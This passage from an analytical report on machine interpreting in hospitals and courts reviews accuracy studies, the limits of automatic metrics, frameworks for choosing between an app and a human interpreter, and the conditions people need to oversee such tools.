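The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.31. Some raters also dropped out as they tired, so eight clinicians rated the first script and only four rated the third. The test used 38 pairs of ratings, which seems to mean one pair per rater, script and direction of translation. The same nine people supplied all the pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the intervals are probably too narrow. Singh and colleagues describe a second analysis as adjusting for clustering by rater, but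 it grouped the ratings by line of dialogue. The researchers could not group them by person because the forms were anonymous.

A bigger limitation for a high-stakes setting is that averages can hide a dangerous error. Suppose every rater gives every line a 5 in both versions, except for one line that the machine gets completely wrong, which every rater scores 1. The average gap is then 4 / 33, or about 0.12, so the machine would pass even if that line contained the dose. Singh and colleagues reviewed the errors and found that most concerned delivery, such as misplaced pauses, but they did not publish a count of clinically significant errors like Feinberg's.

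This largely reconciles the two studies. LingualAI translated short, scripted lines in one well-resourced language pair, with a step that corrects the transcript using medical vocabulary. Google Translate was given long, rambling passages. Even so, it did much better in Spanish than overall, with two serious errors in 14 passages. An average rating of those 14 might also have looked respectable.

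Singh and colleagues also found that LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds per message. They say this falls within a typical conversational pause, but nearly ten seconds is a long silence for someone who has just asked whether she has cancer. The cost is more impressive, at three or four cents for a ten-minute conversation, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video. The machine estimate covers computing but not the staff who would have to supervise the system.

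### Differences between machines

Neither study's results apply to automatic interpreting in general, because systems differ widely. Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, compared the three tools on 20 real heart and lung consultations at a hospital in Taiwan. UD Talk is a Japanese captioning app. The researchers used the versions available between April and September 2025, and ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o.

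Eight medical interpreters rated how accurately three systems translated 40 utterances, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's median score was 5, while Google Translate and UD Talk each scored 2. Google Translate and UD Talk are hardly separate systems, since UD Talk relies mainly on Google's technology for translation and the two gave identical output for 87% of 2,450 utterances.

The study used human interpreters only as judges, so it cannot show how close GPT-4o came to matching one. GPT-4o also did not have to understand speech, because it received written transcripts that people had checked, with each speaker labelled and the type of clinic specified. Google Translate received the transcripts without those details, and a research assistant read them aloud to UD Talk. An investigator chose the 40 utterances after removing those that all three systems had translated identically, which would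 tend to exaggerate the differences between the systems.

Fourteen Japanese speakers without interpreting training also rated their satisfaction with 25 utterances. The paper's text reports a median of 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for the other two, but the table lists the 5 under UD Talk. Ten of the 14 later recommended ChatGPT, so the table's columns are probably in the wrong order.

One example shows how such ratings can miss an error. A family member said that a patient's kidney readings were very bad and that he really could not have any more injections. Google Translate and UD Talk produced a phrase about the kidney's index finger, which no Japanese doctor would take seriously. GPT-4o translated the kidney term correctly but added that the family member had been told injections were out of the question, which is not in the Chinese. A doctor could mistake this for another clinician's advice. The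 expert commentary praises GPT-4o's kidney term but does not mention the addition.

The ranking also changes with the language. Chao and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of translated patient instructions in which ChatGPT beat Google Translate in Spanish, did worse in Vietnamese and produced poor translations in Russian. They say their own results may not hold for newer models. The same caveat applies to all of these studies, so a hospital choosing a product in late 2026 would need to test the version it will use.

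### Errors by human interpreters

Human interpreters set the standard in these comparisons, but they also make mistakes. Figurative language is a good test because a literal translation often fails. A depressed patient who says "se me despega mi cabeza" means she is losing her mind, but the literal translation is roughly "my head is peeling away."

*The Use of Automated Machine Translation to Translate Figurative Language* (Tougas, Chan and colleagues, 2022) examined how human interpreters and software handled figurative expressions in psychiatric interviews with six Spanish-speaking patients. Each patient spoke once to an English-speaking psychiatrist through an interpreter and once to a Spanish-speaking interviewer. Software transcribed the all-Spanish interview and translated it into English subtitles for a psychiatrist who watched the recording later. Neither speaker in that interview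 needed the translation in order to reply, so the study did not test automatic interpreting.

The interpreters translated 52% of the figurative expressions accurately and the software 30%. With only six patients, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The interpreters' score is more surprising than the software's, which is now mainly of historical interest. They failed to translate almost half of these expressions accurately, in a field where diagnosis depends heavily on how patients describe their feelings.

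The patients also spoke only 46 words per minute with the interpreter, compared with 90 in the Spanish interviews. Tougas and colleagues suggest that people simplify what they say when they have to keep pausing. But much of the difference may arise because the researchers divided the patient's words by the length of the whole interview, and a consecutive interpreter speaks for a good part of that time. The patients did use fewer figurative expressions with the interpreter, roughly 0.44 per 100 words instead of 0.68, so they may have simplified what they said as well. Consecutive automatic interpreting would also make patients pause, so this doesn't favour machines.

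Feinberg and colleagues cite research in which ad hoc interpreters made clinically significant errors more often than professionals did, but give no rates. Chao and colleagues describe a review of 29 studies that found communication was best and patient satisfaction highest when a professional interpreter was in the room. Any interpreter was better than none, and relatives were useful in some private settings.

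Neither Feinberg nor Singh tested an ad hoc interpreter alongside the machine. This is unfortunate, because a nurse who has no qualified interpreter at night needs to know whether the app would do better than the patient's son, not just that it does worse than a trained interpreter.

### What automatic metrics measure and miss

Comparing automatic interpreting with human interpreters is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic metrics. *What do the metrics mean?* (Downie and Moorkens, 2026) traces the first of these to a United States defence research programme, where the aim was to avoid the cost and subjectivity of human judges. The metrics were designed so that developers could quickly check whether a change had improved a system.

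BLEU, the most widely used metric, gives higher scores to wording that overlaps with a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "take two tablets every morning with food". A system that outputs "take ten tablets every morning with food" matches six of its seven words and four of its six word pairs. Another system outputs "each morning, have two pills with a meal", which is a good translation but matches only three of its eight words and none of its word pairs. BLEU would score the first output much higher, even though it tells the patient to take an overdose.

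Adding more reference translations helps a little, but no set can cover every correct wording. Downie and Moorkens note that many researchers in machine translation have turned against BLEU, partly because it rewarded developers for building systems that scored well on it. Newer metrics use language models, which can treat "pills" and "tablets" as equivalent.

Some of these compare the translation directly with the original, without a reference, which researchers call quality estimation. In *Exploring the Correlation between Human and Machine Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Wang and Fantinuoli (2024) tested several such methods. Three professional interpreters and the KUDO system, made by a company where Fantinuoli worked, translated 12 English speeches into Spanish, and 18 people rated excerpts for accuracy. GPT-3.5, asked only to rate the similarity of two sentences from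 1 to 5, gave the scores closest to theirs. Another model's scores showed almost no relationship with the human ratings.

But the human raters barely agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.0964, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be partly because half were professional interpreters and half were bilingual people without such training. An automatic score that only tracks such inconsistent ratings is unlikely to be a reliable measure of accuracy. Wang and Fantinuoli acknowledge that the low agreement limits their findings, and they do not report whether the human interpreters or the machine did better.

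Downie and Moorkens raise the more basic objection that automatic metrics measure how closely a translation corresponds to a source text, whereas the quality of interpreting depends on whether it achieved its purpose for the people involved. They cite two studies of church interpreting in which interpreters added linking words. One researcher regarded these additions as an aid to understanding, while the other counted them as errors. In another study, everyone attending a philosophy conference said that fidelity to the original meaning mattered most, but no two agreed on what that was.

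Downie and Moorkens are right that a score cannot settle questions like these, but their argument is weaker for the errors that matter most in a clinic. A changed dose or a lost "not" is wrong in any context, and software that compared numbers and negations could find many such errors without understanding the purpose of the visit. Metrics are also useful for comparing one automatic system with another, which is what they were invented for. Downie and Moorkens accept this use, as long as nobody mistakes the score for a measure of how well a system will serve a patient.

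Singh and colleagues rejected BLEU because it does not measure delays, people talking over one another or how natural the voice sounds. If they had relied on it, they would have missed the qualities on which LingualAI did worst.

### From recordings to live conversations

In a live conversation, people can repeat themselves, point at things and notice when an answer makes no sense, so a machine may work better than it does on recordings. It may also work worse, because patients mumble and interrupt. Downie and Moorkens summarise a 2024 evaluation by Hudelson and Chappuis in which doctors and patients used translation apps in real consultations. Results were better for European languages and for speakers who used plain language and full sentences. Patients were much more satisfied than the medical staff, who thought the apps suited only factual exchanges with little emotional or cultural content.

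Feinberg and colleagues cite figures, possibly from the same study, showing that health professionals felt they had achieved their goals in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%. Feinberg and colleagues suspect the clinicians overestimated their success. The figures could also mean that a clumsy conversation is often good enough. To find out, someone who speaks both languages would have to check recordings of the consultations, because satisfaction surveys can't reveal errors that the participants didn't notice.

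Hospitals are now running or considering trials that could provide better evidence. Monash Health's trial in Melbourne covers consultations and inpatient care. As Lagonsin reported, the hospital network and Heidi, the company behind the tool, are developing and evaluating it together, so an independent check of the results would be valuable. Carlow Nationalist's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (2026) describes a Dublin hospital that is looking for technology to help with patients who speak little or no English. The hospital booked interpreters about 26 times a day in the previous year.

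Emerson (2026), in the Irish Times column *Lost in translation*, argues that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. An emergency department is a noisy and stressful place to test it. But "work" there may mean that a patient got the right treatment, and staff can check what they hear against an examination, a scan or a blood test. The result may not carry over to a court, which often has only the witness's words.

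Medical scoring would suit a court badly because a clinician can reasonably accept "swelling" for "cyst", but a lawyer may build a cross-examination on a witness's exact choice of word. Ratings by lawyers would not necessarily solve the problem. Downie and Moorkens describe a 2009 survey by Lee in which legal professionals expected interpreters to reproduce a speaker's grammatical errors, but almost half of them admitted that such errors made them suspect a problem with the interpreting. Lawyers might therefore give a machine that corrected a witness's grammar better ratings than a human interpreter who reproduced the errors as expected.

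The conference tests by Fantinuoli and Prandi and by Wang and Fantinuoli are a poor model for courts and police stations, because they used speeches, in which one person talks and the audience listens. AVIDICUS, a series of European projects on video interpreting in legal settings, is a better model. Its researchers counted errors and also studied how people took turns, how tired the interpreters became and whether they could see what was happening in the room.

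## How to choose between a machine and a human interpreter

A nurse who needs to talk to a patient at nine in the evening can't always get a qualified interpreter straight away. She may have to choose between waiting for one, using an ad hoc interpreter, using a machine, and going without interpreting. In GALA's *Challenges for Machine Interpreting in High-Risk Scenarios* (2024), an article for a language-industry association, Fantinuoli notes that the stakes are just as high when no translation is available. He was then chief technology officer of the vendor KUDO, but his point is valid, since a patient who can't tell anyone about her penicillin allergy is in danger too.

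### What the alternatives are

Waits for an interpreter vary widely, even in a well-supplied hospital. *Assessment of the efficiency of language interpreter services* (Burkle, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 318 patients with limited English who came to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota for surgery or other procedures in 2016. When staff had to call an interpreter to come in person, the median wait was 23 minutes and the longest was 100. The clinic cancelled no procedures for lack of an interpreter, partly because staff could use phone or video interpreters, as they did for 64 patients.

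In one year, the Mayo Clinic needed the equivalent of 43 full-time interpreters and spent $5.8 million on language services. Few hospitals have those resources. Burkle and colleagues also cite a 2010 survey of emergency departments, in which 78% of respondents said they could provide language help within 15 minutes in their most common foreign language, but only 48% said they could do so in their third most common.

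The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the hospital has a contract for phone or video interpreting. If it does, staff can call an interpreter instead of using the app. Otherwise, the alternatives to the app are a long wait or help from a bilingual porter.

Even a moderate wait discourages staff from using an interpreter for a quick question. *Nurses' Experiences of Working With Healthcare Interpreters*, a 2025 review, quotes a nurse who would use interpreters far more often if she didn't have to call and wait 25 minutes. Many staff turn to whoever is nearby. In *What is needed in culturally competent healthcare systems*, interpreters at Australian hospitals say that staff would ask a cleaner to interpret, or start with the patient's daughter if she arrived before the booked interpreter. A relative knows the patient and may notice an answer that makes no sense. But Burkle and colleagues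 cite a study of filmed consultations in which relatives were more likely than professional interpreters to speak for themselves instead of passing on what the patient said.

Waiting can also harm patients. In *Language interpretation conditions and boundaries in multilingual and multicultural emergency healthcare*, many Swedish emergency staff said that patients who need an interpreter usually wait longer, and that some worry or leave without care.

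### Factors that affect the choice

| Factor | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility of harm | The cost of an error that nobody catches. A clerk can correct a wrong appointment time, but a surgeon cannot undo an operation. |
| Chance that someone notices an error | The share of errors that go on to do harm. A date on a screen is easier to check than a description of pain. |
| Language pair | The machine's error rate, and often the wait for an interpreter. |
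| Need for dialogue or trust | Whether translated sentences are enough. A patient may reveal abuse only after several careful questions. |
| Vulnerability | Both the error rate and the chance of noticing. A confused or frightened patient speaks less clearly and is less likely to object. |
| Confidentiality | Who learns what the patient says: a relative, an interpreter or a software company. |
| Urgency | The cost of waiting. |
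| The person's own choice | Which options staff can fairly use. |

A hospital is most likely to need a machine for an uncommon language, because interpreters are scarce, but machines are also likely to perform worst in those languages. Feinberg and colleagues found that Google Translate did worse in the less common languages they tested than in Spanish and Vietnamese.

The choice is harder when the subject is sensitive. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, expresses most concern about automatic interpreting in conversations about subjects such as mental health, sexually transmitted infections and the end of life, where a lost tone or a changed meaning does particular damage. Yet some patients may prefer to have nobody else in the room. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* (Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues, 2025), a Mandarin-speaking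 parent made this point, provided the translation was good enough. In a small language community, the interpreter may also know the patient's family. A phone interpreter from another city is often better than an app in these cases, because she gives the patient some distance and can still ask what the patient means.

A patient's choice to accept machine interpreting is meaningful only if there is a real alternative. A parent who accepts the app because the alternative is a three-hour wait with a sick child has had little choice. The US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care recommends that hospitals let both patient and clinician accept or decline the machine each time they use it, with a qualified interpreter as the other option, and presents this as a question for hospitals to answer before they buy (NCIHC, 2024). The *AUSIT Position Statement on the use of machine translation*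 (Hlavac, 2025), from Australia's professional association for translators and interpreters, adds that people should be able to decline without penalty and switch to a human interpreter at any time.

Patients may also agree to use the machine without having judged the risk. The same Mandarin-speaking parent said they could not tell whether Google Translate was accurate. Hospitals shouldn't treat a patient's agreement as evidence that the app is safe enough.

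### What users say they want

The largest survey on the subject comes from the Stakeholders Advocating for Fair and Ethical AI in Interpreting (SAFE-AI) Task Force, a mostly American group of interpreters, language companies and researchers. The market-research firm CSA Research began surveying for the task force in November 2023. The task force's *Federal Interagency Language Roundtable Update* (2024) summarises the answers of 2,543 people, including about 250 who use interpreters themselves.

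Of those users, 78% fully trusted a face-to-face interpreter and 56% a remote one. Fewer fully trusted an untrained bilingual person (21%), an app from the organisation providing the service (10%) or an app they had found themselves (5%). About half said that a machine caused them more stress, though 31% agreed that they would prefer one in some situations. Most (89%) wanted to know whether a person or a machine was interpreting.

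In this survey, 44% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that a machine is better than no interpreter (36% and 8%, respectively). SAFE-AI Task Force's *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024), a later set of slides, reports that only 8% agreed, but that is just the share who strongly agreed.

Two-thirds of the respondents to CSA Research's survey were interpreters, who may lose work to these systems, and only 11% of respondents had hands-on experience with automatic interpreting. CSA Research weighted the results by group, which helps correct the imbalance but doesn't make up for the respondents' inexperience. The survey also predates the current systems.

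In 2024, Ficerai-Garland and colleagues interviewed 20 parents and other caregivers and 22 clinicians from a children's hospital in the eastern United States. The interviewees generally preferred human interpreters, but they saw uses for a machine in the evenings, at weekends and in short exchanges with nurses. Some had already used one in more serious situations. A Pashto-speaking parent relied on Google Translate when a daughter had severe toothache and no interpreter was available. An intensive-care doctor had switched to it several times when nobody could hear the phone interpreter well or when the interpreter's questions and answers didn't make sense. Replacing a bad human service in this way is a different decision from replacing a good one.

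### Why the task matters more than the building

Suppose the Polish-speaking patient from the earlier sections visits an outpatient clinic. At the front desk, she asks to move her next appointment. In a consulting room, a surgeon asks for her consent to remove her gallbladder. Back in the waiting room, she develops chest pain, and the nearest interpreter is 20 minutes away.

The right choice depends on the situation, even when the patient, the language and the app are the same. If the clerk's app gets the date wrong, the patient can see it on the appointment card and point to another day. If the surgeon's app leaves out a risk of the operation, the patient won't know there was anything to ask about. When the patient has chest pain, waiting for a human interpreter is itself dangerous. Banning apps throughout the clinic would make booking needlessly harder, while allowing them everywhere would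 let the surgeon use one for consent.

Fantinuoli also separates requesting an appointment from a consultation, and survey respondents made a similar distinction. In the SAFE-AI survey, 54% of users thought automatic interpreting mostly or totally suitable for low-risk conversations, and 16% for high-risk ones. Among people who arrange or provide interpreting, 57% thought it suitable for scheduling. Boostlingo's *Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI* reports that in 2026, 85% of respondents accepted it for scheduling and billing if a human interpreter was available as backup. That survey had only 123 respondents, and Boostlingo sells automatic interpreting.

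A booking can turn into a medical conversation, for instance if the patient asks whether to stop her blood thinner before the operation. Staff therefore need to know which subjects should make them stop using the machine, as well as which conversations they may start with it.

### A simple model of the choice

Arithmetic can show when a wait is worthwhile. For each option,

expected loss = n × p × (1 − d) × h + w

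Here *n* is the number of consequential segments, the parts of the conversation in which a mistake could do harm. The error rate *p* is the chance that a segment contains a serious error, and *d* is the share of errors that someone catches in time. The average harm from an uncaught error is *h*, and *w* is the harm from waiting.

Suppose a conversation has ten consequential segments. Feinberg's study gives error rates of 0.333 for the app and 0.048 for the interpreters. Suppose also that people catch 20% of the app's errors in time and 50% of the interpreter's, since an interpreter can notice her own mistake or ask a question.

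For the app, which is available at once:

10 × 0.333 × (1 − 0.2) × h ≈ 2.66h

For the interpreter:

10 × 0.048 × (1 − 0.5) × h + w = 0.24h + w

Waiting is better than using the app if w is below 2.42h, that is, if the wait does less harm than about 2.4 uncaught errors.

The table shows the same calculation for different groups of languages, using the app's and the interpreters' error rates for each group. The last row covers all six languages again, but shows the result if we assume that people catch 80% of the app's errors.

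| Case | App now | Interpreter after a wait | Wait if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six languages | 2.66h | 0.24h + w | 2.42h |
| Spanish and Vietnamese | 1.14h | 0.18h + w | 0.96h |
| Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili | 3.43h | 0.27h + w | 3.16h |
| All six, 80% of app errors caught | 0.67h | 0.24h + w | 0.43h |

For Spanish and Vietnamese, the app's error rate falls to 14.3% and the interpreters' to 3.6%. The case for waiting is then less than half as strong, though still substantial. If the interpreters' rate stayed at the overall 4.8%, the threshold would be 0.90h instead of 0.96h.

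Catching more errors makes an even bigger difference than switching to a common language. Still, the app would match an interpreter who is already in the room only if people caught about 93% of its errors, which would be hard.

With the Mayo Clinic's median wait of 23 minutes, the app is preferable under this threshold only if each minute of waiting does more than about a tenth as much harm as an uncaught error. That seems unlikely when a doctor is explaining a new long-term drug, but quite possible when a patient may be having a stroke. In Boostlingo's survey, about three in four respondents said they would turn to AI for routine, lower-risk conversations once the wait passed five minutes. That may be reasonable, since *h* is small in such conversations.

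Staff can also combine the two. If they use the app for one urgent segment and the interpreter for the other nine, the expected loss from errors is about 0.48h, far below the 2.66h from using the app for all ten. The patient can also communicate with staff while waiting for the interpreter.

### Where the model can mislead

Only the error rates come from data; *d*, *h* and *w* are assumptions. The error rates also fit some conversations badly. Ten of Feinberg's passages amount to nearly 800 words from the doctor. A question such as "Where does it hurt?" is much shorter and probably less error-prone. The study tested only what doctors said, so the model has no measured error rate for the patient's replies.

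As with the ratings of LingualAI, an average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that 99 of every 100 uncaught errors do one unit of harm each and the other does 1,000 units. The average, *h*, is about 11 units, and more than 90% of it comes from that one error. A hospital that reviewed 50 uncaught errors would have about a 60% chance of missing the disastrous kind. If it did, it would estimate *h* at one unit and accept the app in many conversations where it should wait for a human interpreter. For decisions such as consent to surgery, setting a limit on the worst acceptable outcome is safer than relying on an average.

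The model also adds together harms to different people. If the hospital counts a delayed clinic as part of *w*, it is weighing its own convenience against the patient's injury, and the patient did not choose the tool. A fairer calculation would include in *w* only the harm the patient suffers by waiting, and would treat the hospital's costs separately. This matters because cost is rarely the official reason for using a machine. In the SAFE-AI survey, 82% of respondents called the required accuracy a major criterion for the decision, and only 32% said the same of cost. But 68% of those who arrange or provide interpreting agreed that clients want automation only to reduce costs.

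Going without interpreting should be considered separately because everybody knows that nothing is getting across, so few misunderstandings go unnoticed. Almost all the harm comes from treating a patient without hearing her account. If a doctor can safely splint a broken wrist now and talk later, going without interpreting may be less dangerous than a fluent mistranslation. It is probably more dangerous if he has to give a drug and doesn't know about her allergies. In that case, he could try an interpreting app just to ask about allergies and check the answer against her records.

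### How published schemes sort the same encounters

As a quick test, Fantinuoli counts a conversation as high-risk if it involves making a decision, but not if it only gives information. He calls this too simple and wants a system of categories with several dimensions. He is right, because misunderstood information can be dangerous too. A patient told "Don't eat anything after midnight" has no decision to make, but if she hears "before midnight" and has breakfast, she may inhale food under the anaesthetic.

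Another scheme, which grew out of research on British public services, plots how high the stakes are against how heavily people rely on the machine. Heavy reliance may be acceptable when the stakes are low, as when a porter gives directions, but should be avoided when they are high. Relying less on the machine helps only if the other source of understanding is good. A bilingual nurse who follows both sides might provide that, whereas a social worker who checks an interpreter with an app is using a tool that is probably less reliable than the interpreter.

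The chart is useful because it separates the stakes from the reliance on the app. Staff can't lower the stakes of an operation, but they can rely less on the app by using a professionally translated consent form, diagrams or a phone interpreter. The form is especially easy to provide, since the hospital can pay for one good translation and use it for years.

The SAFE-AI Task Force has produced three kinds of help. Its June 2024 guidance sets out general principles: end-user autonomy, safety and wellbeing, transparency, human oversight, and privacy and security (SAFE-AI Task Force, 2024). The Task Force based these on its surveys, a study of sign-language users' concerns, and public comment. A clerk could agree with every principle and still not know whether to use a machine interpreter with the patient at the desk.

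The slides from October 2024 are more specific. Staff first decide whether the encounter is low-risk, and if it isn't, they should use a human interpreter. If it is low-risk and simple, they can use the machine. If it is low-risk but complex, they can use the machine with human oversight, provided that it can handle the content, and otherwise they need a human interpreter. The flowchart beside these written steps differs slightly, because it appears to require human oversight even for simple, low-risk conversations. The difference matters because the machine saves very little if a person has to listen to every booking.

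The group's toolkit for buyers followed in August 2025. Part A consists of five checklists, which cover an organisation's readiness, particular settings, risk, vendors and requests for bids (SAFE AI Task Force, 2025). The checklist for requesting bids includes requirements for a pilot and for human backup. According to Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, a trade-press account, the risk checklist uses a five-point scale from "no risk" to "high risk" but deliberately leaves low and high risk undefined so that each organisation can judge its own situation. The group has also announced Part B, on technical specifications, and Part C, on law and daily procedures, but neither seems to have been published yet.

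Leaving the terms undefined allows for local differences, since a city hospital with staff interpreters and a rural clinic have different alternatives. But it also lets an organisation that wants to save money score itself leniently. A hospital could guard against this by having its interpreters and some patients score the same examples as its managers before anyone discusses the price.

The table applies each scheme to the Polish-speaking patient's three encounters.

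| Scheme | Moving an appointment | Consent to surgery | Chest pain, interpreter 20 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantinuoli's informing or deciding | Machine | High-risk | "Lie down" informs, but questions about her drugs lead to a decision |
| Stakes and reliance | Machine acceptable | Avoid relying on the machine | In the same part of the chart as consent, though urgency may justify using it |
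| SAFE-AI's four steps | Machine, perhaps with oversight | Human interpreter | Human interpreter, with no step for the wait |
| SAFE AI's toolkit | Depends on the hospital's own score | Depends on the hospital's own score | Depends on the hospital's own score |
| Expected-loss model | Machine, with the date on screen | Wait for the interpreter | Machine for the first questions while the interpreter is on the way |

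The schemes mostly give the same answer for the appointment and for consent, except the toolkit, which leaves the decision to the hospital. They differ on the chest pain because they treat urgency differently. SAFE-AI's four steps require a human interpreter when the risk is high, but give no guidance for the 20 minutes before one arrives. The expected-loss model includes the wait, so it favours using the app at once. The nurse can call for help and get a heart tracing without a shared language, which makes waiting less harmful, and use the app only for a few short questions whose answers she can check, such as where the pain is.

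Users seem wary of automatic interpreting in urgent conversations. In the SAFE-AI survey, only 26% thought it suitable for these, compared with 40% for non-urgent ones. They may have been thinking of the harm an error could do in an emergency, rather than the harm from waiting. They were asked whether the machine was suitable, not whether it was better than nothing.

Some guidance bases the choice on whether an interpreter is available. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* concludes that Google Translate can improve communication in non-critical consultations when no interpreter is available, if staff use it carefully. *Legal, ethical, and policy challenges of artificial intelligence translation tools in healthcare*, a 2025 policy paper, gives more weight to the complexity of the care, such as whether the conversation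 covers a diagnosis or the risks of treatment. It also argues that hospital guidelines should help clinicians decide whether to use a machine before telling them how to use it well. A hospital needs both conditions, because without a test of complexity, staff could routinely cite the lack of an interpreter to justify using an app to obtain consent.

An interpreter and a machine can also work together. Hlavac describes six arrangements, from an interpreter working alone to a machine working alone, including ones where the interpreter reads a machine's transcript or corrects the machine. Hlavac gives some advice on which methods of written translation suit which stakes, but none on the six interpreting arrangements, so a hospital still has to decide which ones suit its own conversations.

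### Machines first or humans by default

In GALA's *AI-First Interpreting Approach* (2025), Fantinuoli sets out the case for using machines first: they are cheap and need no scheduling, and some public services can't find enough interpreters. He expects automatic tools to become the standard, with people called in mainly when the machine isn't good enough, much as most people now book travel online while agents handle luxury trips and complicated itineraries. He predicts that automatic interpreting will be virtually indistinguishable from human interpreting by 2030, and calls this conservative.

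The best argument for this approach is that a machine could cover conversations that no interpreter covers today. Nobody books an interpreter so that a patient can ask for another blanket or find out when her son may visit, but over a week in hospital these exchanges may matter a lot to her. A machine could also take over routine bookings so that interpreters reach consent conversations sooner.

The forecast is a weaker argument. Fantinuoli himself wrote in 2025 that machine interpreting was still clearly below the quality of professionals, and he warns that an illusion of perfection could make people complacent. Better quality in 2030 wouldn't justify using today's system for consent. The comparison with travel agents also doesn't hold in a clinic, because a traveller who books online can see that the date is wrong, but a patient can't check a translation from a language she doesn't speak.

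Defaults matter most to people who have trouble objecting. Under a machine-first policy, a patient who wants a human interpreter has to notice a problem and ask for a person, possibly through the app she distrusts. If the default is a human interpreter, the clinician, who speaks the hospital's language and knows its procedures, has to justify using the machine. This is a good reason to make human interpreters the default for consequential conversations, even if machines improve a great deal. Another reason is that human interpreters had a lower rate of serious errors in Feinberg's study.

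Hospitals often fail to provide a human interpreter even when that is the default. A policy that requires a qualified interpreter does little good if staff respond by using the patient's daughter or by skipping the conversation. Human interpreters also vary in quality, as the intensive-care doctor found. *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*, a 2025 review, recommends that health services strengthen the supply and use of trained interpreters now because of the risks of clinically untested tools. That would address the cause, but it takes time and money, so it won't help the nurse who needs an interpreter tonight.

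Much of the disagreement is over whether to treat the shortage of interpreters as fixed. A hospital partly determines *w* through its staffing and its phone contract, although *w* looks like a given in the model. If the hospital cuts its interpreting budget, waits get longer and the model starts to favour the app, even though the app has not improved. A nurse practitioner told Ficerai-Garland and colleagues of a fear that the shift to AI would lead interpreting services to reduce the number of interpreters.

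A reasonable policy for now would let staff use the machine freely for bookings, directions and small talk, and as a stopgap in an emergency while someone calls an interpreter. For consent, diagnosis and changes of treatment, staff would call a qualified interpreter first and try phone or video before concluding that none is available. The hospital should also track how long patients wait for an interpreter when they need to discuss consent. If those waits grow once the machine is in use, the hospital is replacing interpreters with it and not just filling gaps.

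## What a person needs in order to oversee automatic interpreting

A hospital that lets staff use automatic interpreting, even if only for bookings and emergencies, needs someone to notice when it fails. The doctor or nurse using it can't easily do this. A doctor uses an app with a Polish-speaking patient because he doesn't know Polish, so he can't compare the English he hears with what she said, and she has the same problem with his English.

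Human oversight means arrangements that let a person notice when the machine is failing and correct, stop or replace it in time. This is easier with most other medical software. A radiologist who doubts a program's reading of an X-ray can look at the X-ray herself, but a doctor who does not speak Polish cannot check the machine's interpretation by listening to the patient again.

### Conditions for effective oversight

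Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if they have epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. In a consultation, understanding both languages is the surest way to have it. Someone who doesn't understand both can still use other evidence, such as a pill box or last year's notes. Knowing how the system can fail also helps, for instance that it may cut a sentence off at a pause. It is enough for the doctor to recognise that an answer is too doubtful to act on, even without knowing which word is wrong.

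Causal power means being able to change what happens. The doctor has it if he can pause the machine, ask again and reach a qualified interpreter. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A button that calls an interpreting service would be another if the service has nobody on duty at night.

Self-control is an overseer's ability to stay focused on the task and carry out their decisions. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does work so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander.

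Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, and an overseer's other role can conflict with this aim. A doctor who is running 40 minutes late has a reason to accept the first plausible answer. An official who already doubts an asylum applicant may treat a contradictory date as confirmation and not suspect a machine error.

Time to act and authority to stop are arguably parts of causal power, but they are worth checking separately because an overseer can lack either one while having everything else. Someone who hears a dose interpreted wrongly may have only seconds to interrupt before the conversation moves on, and she needs permission to do so. In court the judge decides whether to halt a hearing, so anyone else who hears an error needs a recognised way to tell the judge at once.

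No single person has to meet all these conditions. The patient knows what she meant, the doctor can stop the consultation, and a bilingual colleague may hear a mistake in the interpreting. But anyone who notices a mistake has to be able to alert the person who can stop the consultation.

| Overseer | What they can notice | What they can do | How soon | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician or judge | Nonsense, contradictions, answers that don't fit the records | Ask again, stop, send for an interpreter | At once | Plausible errors |
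| Patient, witness or applicant | Odd questions and replies | Object or refuse to go on | At once | The objection may have to go through the machine |
| Bilingual staff | Many errors in everyday language | Correct the machine or alert a colleague | Within seconds, if they are in the room | Technical language, other duties, low rank |
| Monitoring interpreter | Most errors, including plausible ones | Correct the machine or take over | Within a sentence or two | Attention and cost |
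| Later reviewer | Errors that people missed at the time | Warn the patient, correct the record, withdraw the system | Hours to weeks | Too late for decisions already made |

### The clinician or judge

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested how much people notice about a translation when they don't know the original language. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Visitors read four short Spanish messages with English translations, judged each translation and chose which of two photographs matched the message. The second and third translations contained errors. In one, the woman wrote in Spanish that she stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English began "Write letters and signs". The photographs for that message showed a floor covered with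 characters and a wall of sticky notes.

The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed errors in meaning. The 63 with no Spanish noticed neither, although other English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences when the researchers were preparing the test. Misleading translations made visitors with little or no Spanish choose the wrong photograph more often, but their confidence did not detectably drop.

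The study used written messages in a game with nothing at stake. The group had only 63 people, so "noticed neither" means that the researchers found no statistically reliable difference. Unlike the visitors, a doctor can examine the patient or rephrase the question, but a judge often has only the witness's words.

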